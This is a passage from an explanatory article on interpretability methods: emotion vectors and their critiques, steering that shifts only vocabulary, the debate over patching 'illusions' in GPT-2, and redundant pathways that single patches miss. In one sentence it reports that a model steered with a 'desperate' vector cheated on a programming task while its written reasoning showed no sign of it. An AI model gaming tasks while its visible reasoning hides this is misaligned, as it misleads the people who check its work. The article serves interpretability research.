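Sofroniew and colleagues say their vectors probably still contain some confounds from the stories. The vectors reflect whichever emotion is relevant at the moment, whether the user's, a fictional character's or the assistant's, and the researchers found no lasting emotional state of the assistant. Another probe meant to find such a state reached 71% accuracy on openly expressed emotions, but the texts that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers also say the results don't imply that the model feels anything.

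Others have questioned how much the reading experiments show. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the procedure with static word vectors, which don't change with context. These vectors also identified emotions in stories that never name them. In the published example for "desperate", a man has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest, so the story is full of words that often occur near "desperate". This result weakens one argument that the probes detect more than vocabulary. It doesn't affect the steering results, though, and static vectors can't easily explain the effect of the Tylenol dose. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, which tries the method on Llama 3.1 8B, points out that Anthropic studied one closed model and released no code.

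### Steering that only changes the wording

A vector can steer a model's text without affecting any decision. A word's score depends on the dot product of the model's final activation and that word's output vector, u. If αv reaches the last layer unchanged, it changes the word's score by about

α (u · v)

leaving aside the final normalisation. With α = 8 and u · v = 0.5, the score rises by 4 and the odds of the word increase about 55 times. A "dishonesty" vector could in this way make a model write "lie" more often without making it lie.

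This is a weakness of the utility experiment, because the sentiment model might have rewarded a direction that only produced words like "wonderful". The emotion vectors favour such words too. Under the logit lens, the "desperate" vector raises the logits of "urgent" and "bankrupt". But the preference test compared only the letters A and B, and making emotional words more likely wouldn't favour either letter. In one programming task, the model steered with "desperate" cheated while its written reasoning showed no sign of emotion. Steering against "calm" did leave signs of emotion in the text, such as "WAIT" in capitals.

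Authors can therefore choose an outcome that doesn't use the concept's vocabulary. They can also remove the parts of v that point towards the output vectors of the obvious words, then steer again. If the behaviour disappears along with the words, the first result may have come from a change in wording.

### A patch can open an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction can change the output as intended even if the model normally doesn't use that direction.

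For a patch to work, the direction must differ between the two texts, and changing it must be able to affect the output. These two properties can come from unrelated parts of the direction. A disconnected part differs between the texts, but nothing later in the model uses it. A dormant part is the same in both texts but would affect the output if it changed. The patch moves the activation along the whole direction, including the dormant part, by a difference that comes from the disconnected part.

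Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. It computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first, 2 times the second and 1 times the third. The first value is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the answer. Now patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the combined direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

1. The hidden values are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), so their dot products with v are 5/√2 and 1/√2.
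2. The difference is 4/√2, and multiplying it by v gives (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding this to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0×3 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 5.

The network now outputs 5 because the patch changed the second value, which is zero for every real input. The third value is still 1, so the output doesn't show that the patch changed the place where the network stores x.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands a bottle of milk to someone. The right next word is "Mary". Earlier research had traced how attention passes along which name came first, and had found no significant role for the small network in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues still used an automatic search to find a direction inside that network whose patch would shift the answer towards "John". For comparison, they ran the same search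 on the residual stream after layer 8. In this table, 0% means the log-odds don't shift, and 100% means the log-odds fall to zero, making the two names equally likely.

| What they patched | Inside the small network | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Intervening on one direction inside the small network had a much larger effect than intervening on the entire activation that contains it. This is the clearest warning sign, and it is easy to check. The search could find a direction with a stronger effect even after the researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones. The network has many such directions because its 3,072 internal values feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the outputs.

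Most probe heatmaps read the residual stream, where the problem is less likely. All earlier updates at a token pass through it, so none can bypass the patch. Makelov and colleagues also found no part of it that is unused by every later component. A probe fitted to labels is also less likely to have the problem than a direction selected for its effect on the output.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how networks really spread information over many dimensions, and argue that the test for illusions can classify good explanations as illusions.

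Their example is the third value in the copying network, (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues consider the right direction. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that part alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the right direction seems to fail.

This depends on the direction's length. The patching formula in both papers assumes a length of 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 returns the output to 5, which removes the loss, whereas Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase it. The test still doesn't work in this network, because the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment. The network has only one output, so every direction that affects that output has the same connected part up to scale. In GPT-2 the small network has 768 outputs, and the test can tell good directions from bad ones.

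Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The patch inside the small network changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that a 50% shift can be trivial, since it could mean a probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025. In GPT-2, however, the right name was on average about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and a shift of 46.7% would reduce this to about 6 times. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share such a task, and that three effects of this size together would change the answer.

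In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that fitting a direction this way probably trains it only to return the other fact's answer. Their objection is convincing, and it applies to any direction fitted and tested on the same texts.

The two groups mostly agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the names task, they changed 70% of answers by intervening in the residual stream and 4% by intervening inside the small network. For someone checking a heatmap, patching both the direction and the whole cell, and testing both patches on new texts, matters more than the argument over the word "illusion".

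### Several pathways to the same answer

Interventions can also miss a real effect. Wu and colleagues found that patching any single attention head in layer 8 changed none of the answers, while patching the layer's whole attention output changed about 48%. Someone who patched only one head at a time would have concluded that the layer's attention didn't matter.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal case in which each pathway is enough by itself. The input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, both copy it, and the output is 1 if either is 1.

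| Intervention | Output when X = 1 | Output when X = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Set A to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network uses both A and B, but switching off either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher might conclude that it uses neither. Keeping only A, or only B, also reproduces the normal behaviour perfectly. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle the question, because "A does it" and "B does it" are equally simple. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 shows that A matters, and the same test shows that B matters too.

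Patches should therefore run in both directions. If 1 stands for a lie, patching the true version into the lie at A has no effect, but patching the lie into the true version has the full effect. If the output had required both components to be 1, the results would be reversed. A heatmap made from patches in only one direction could be dark at cells that the model uses.

In the window example, the model can answer the later question by attending to "saw", "it", or "window". Patching one of these tokens leaves the other two in place, and projecting out a direction at one layer doesn't stop later layers from writing it again. One can instead patch all three tokens at once, or project the direction out at every layer and token, and compare the effect with that of a random intervention that causes the same total disturbance. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cautions that the backup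 pathways in a large network may depend on the context, so nobody knows in advance which combination of interventions will reveal them.
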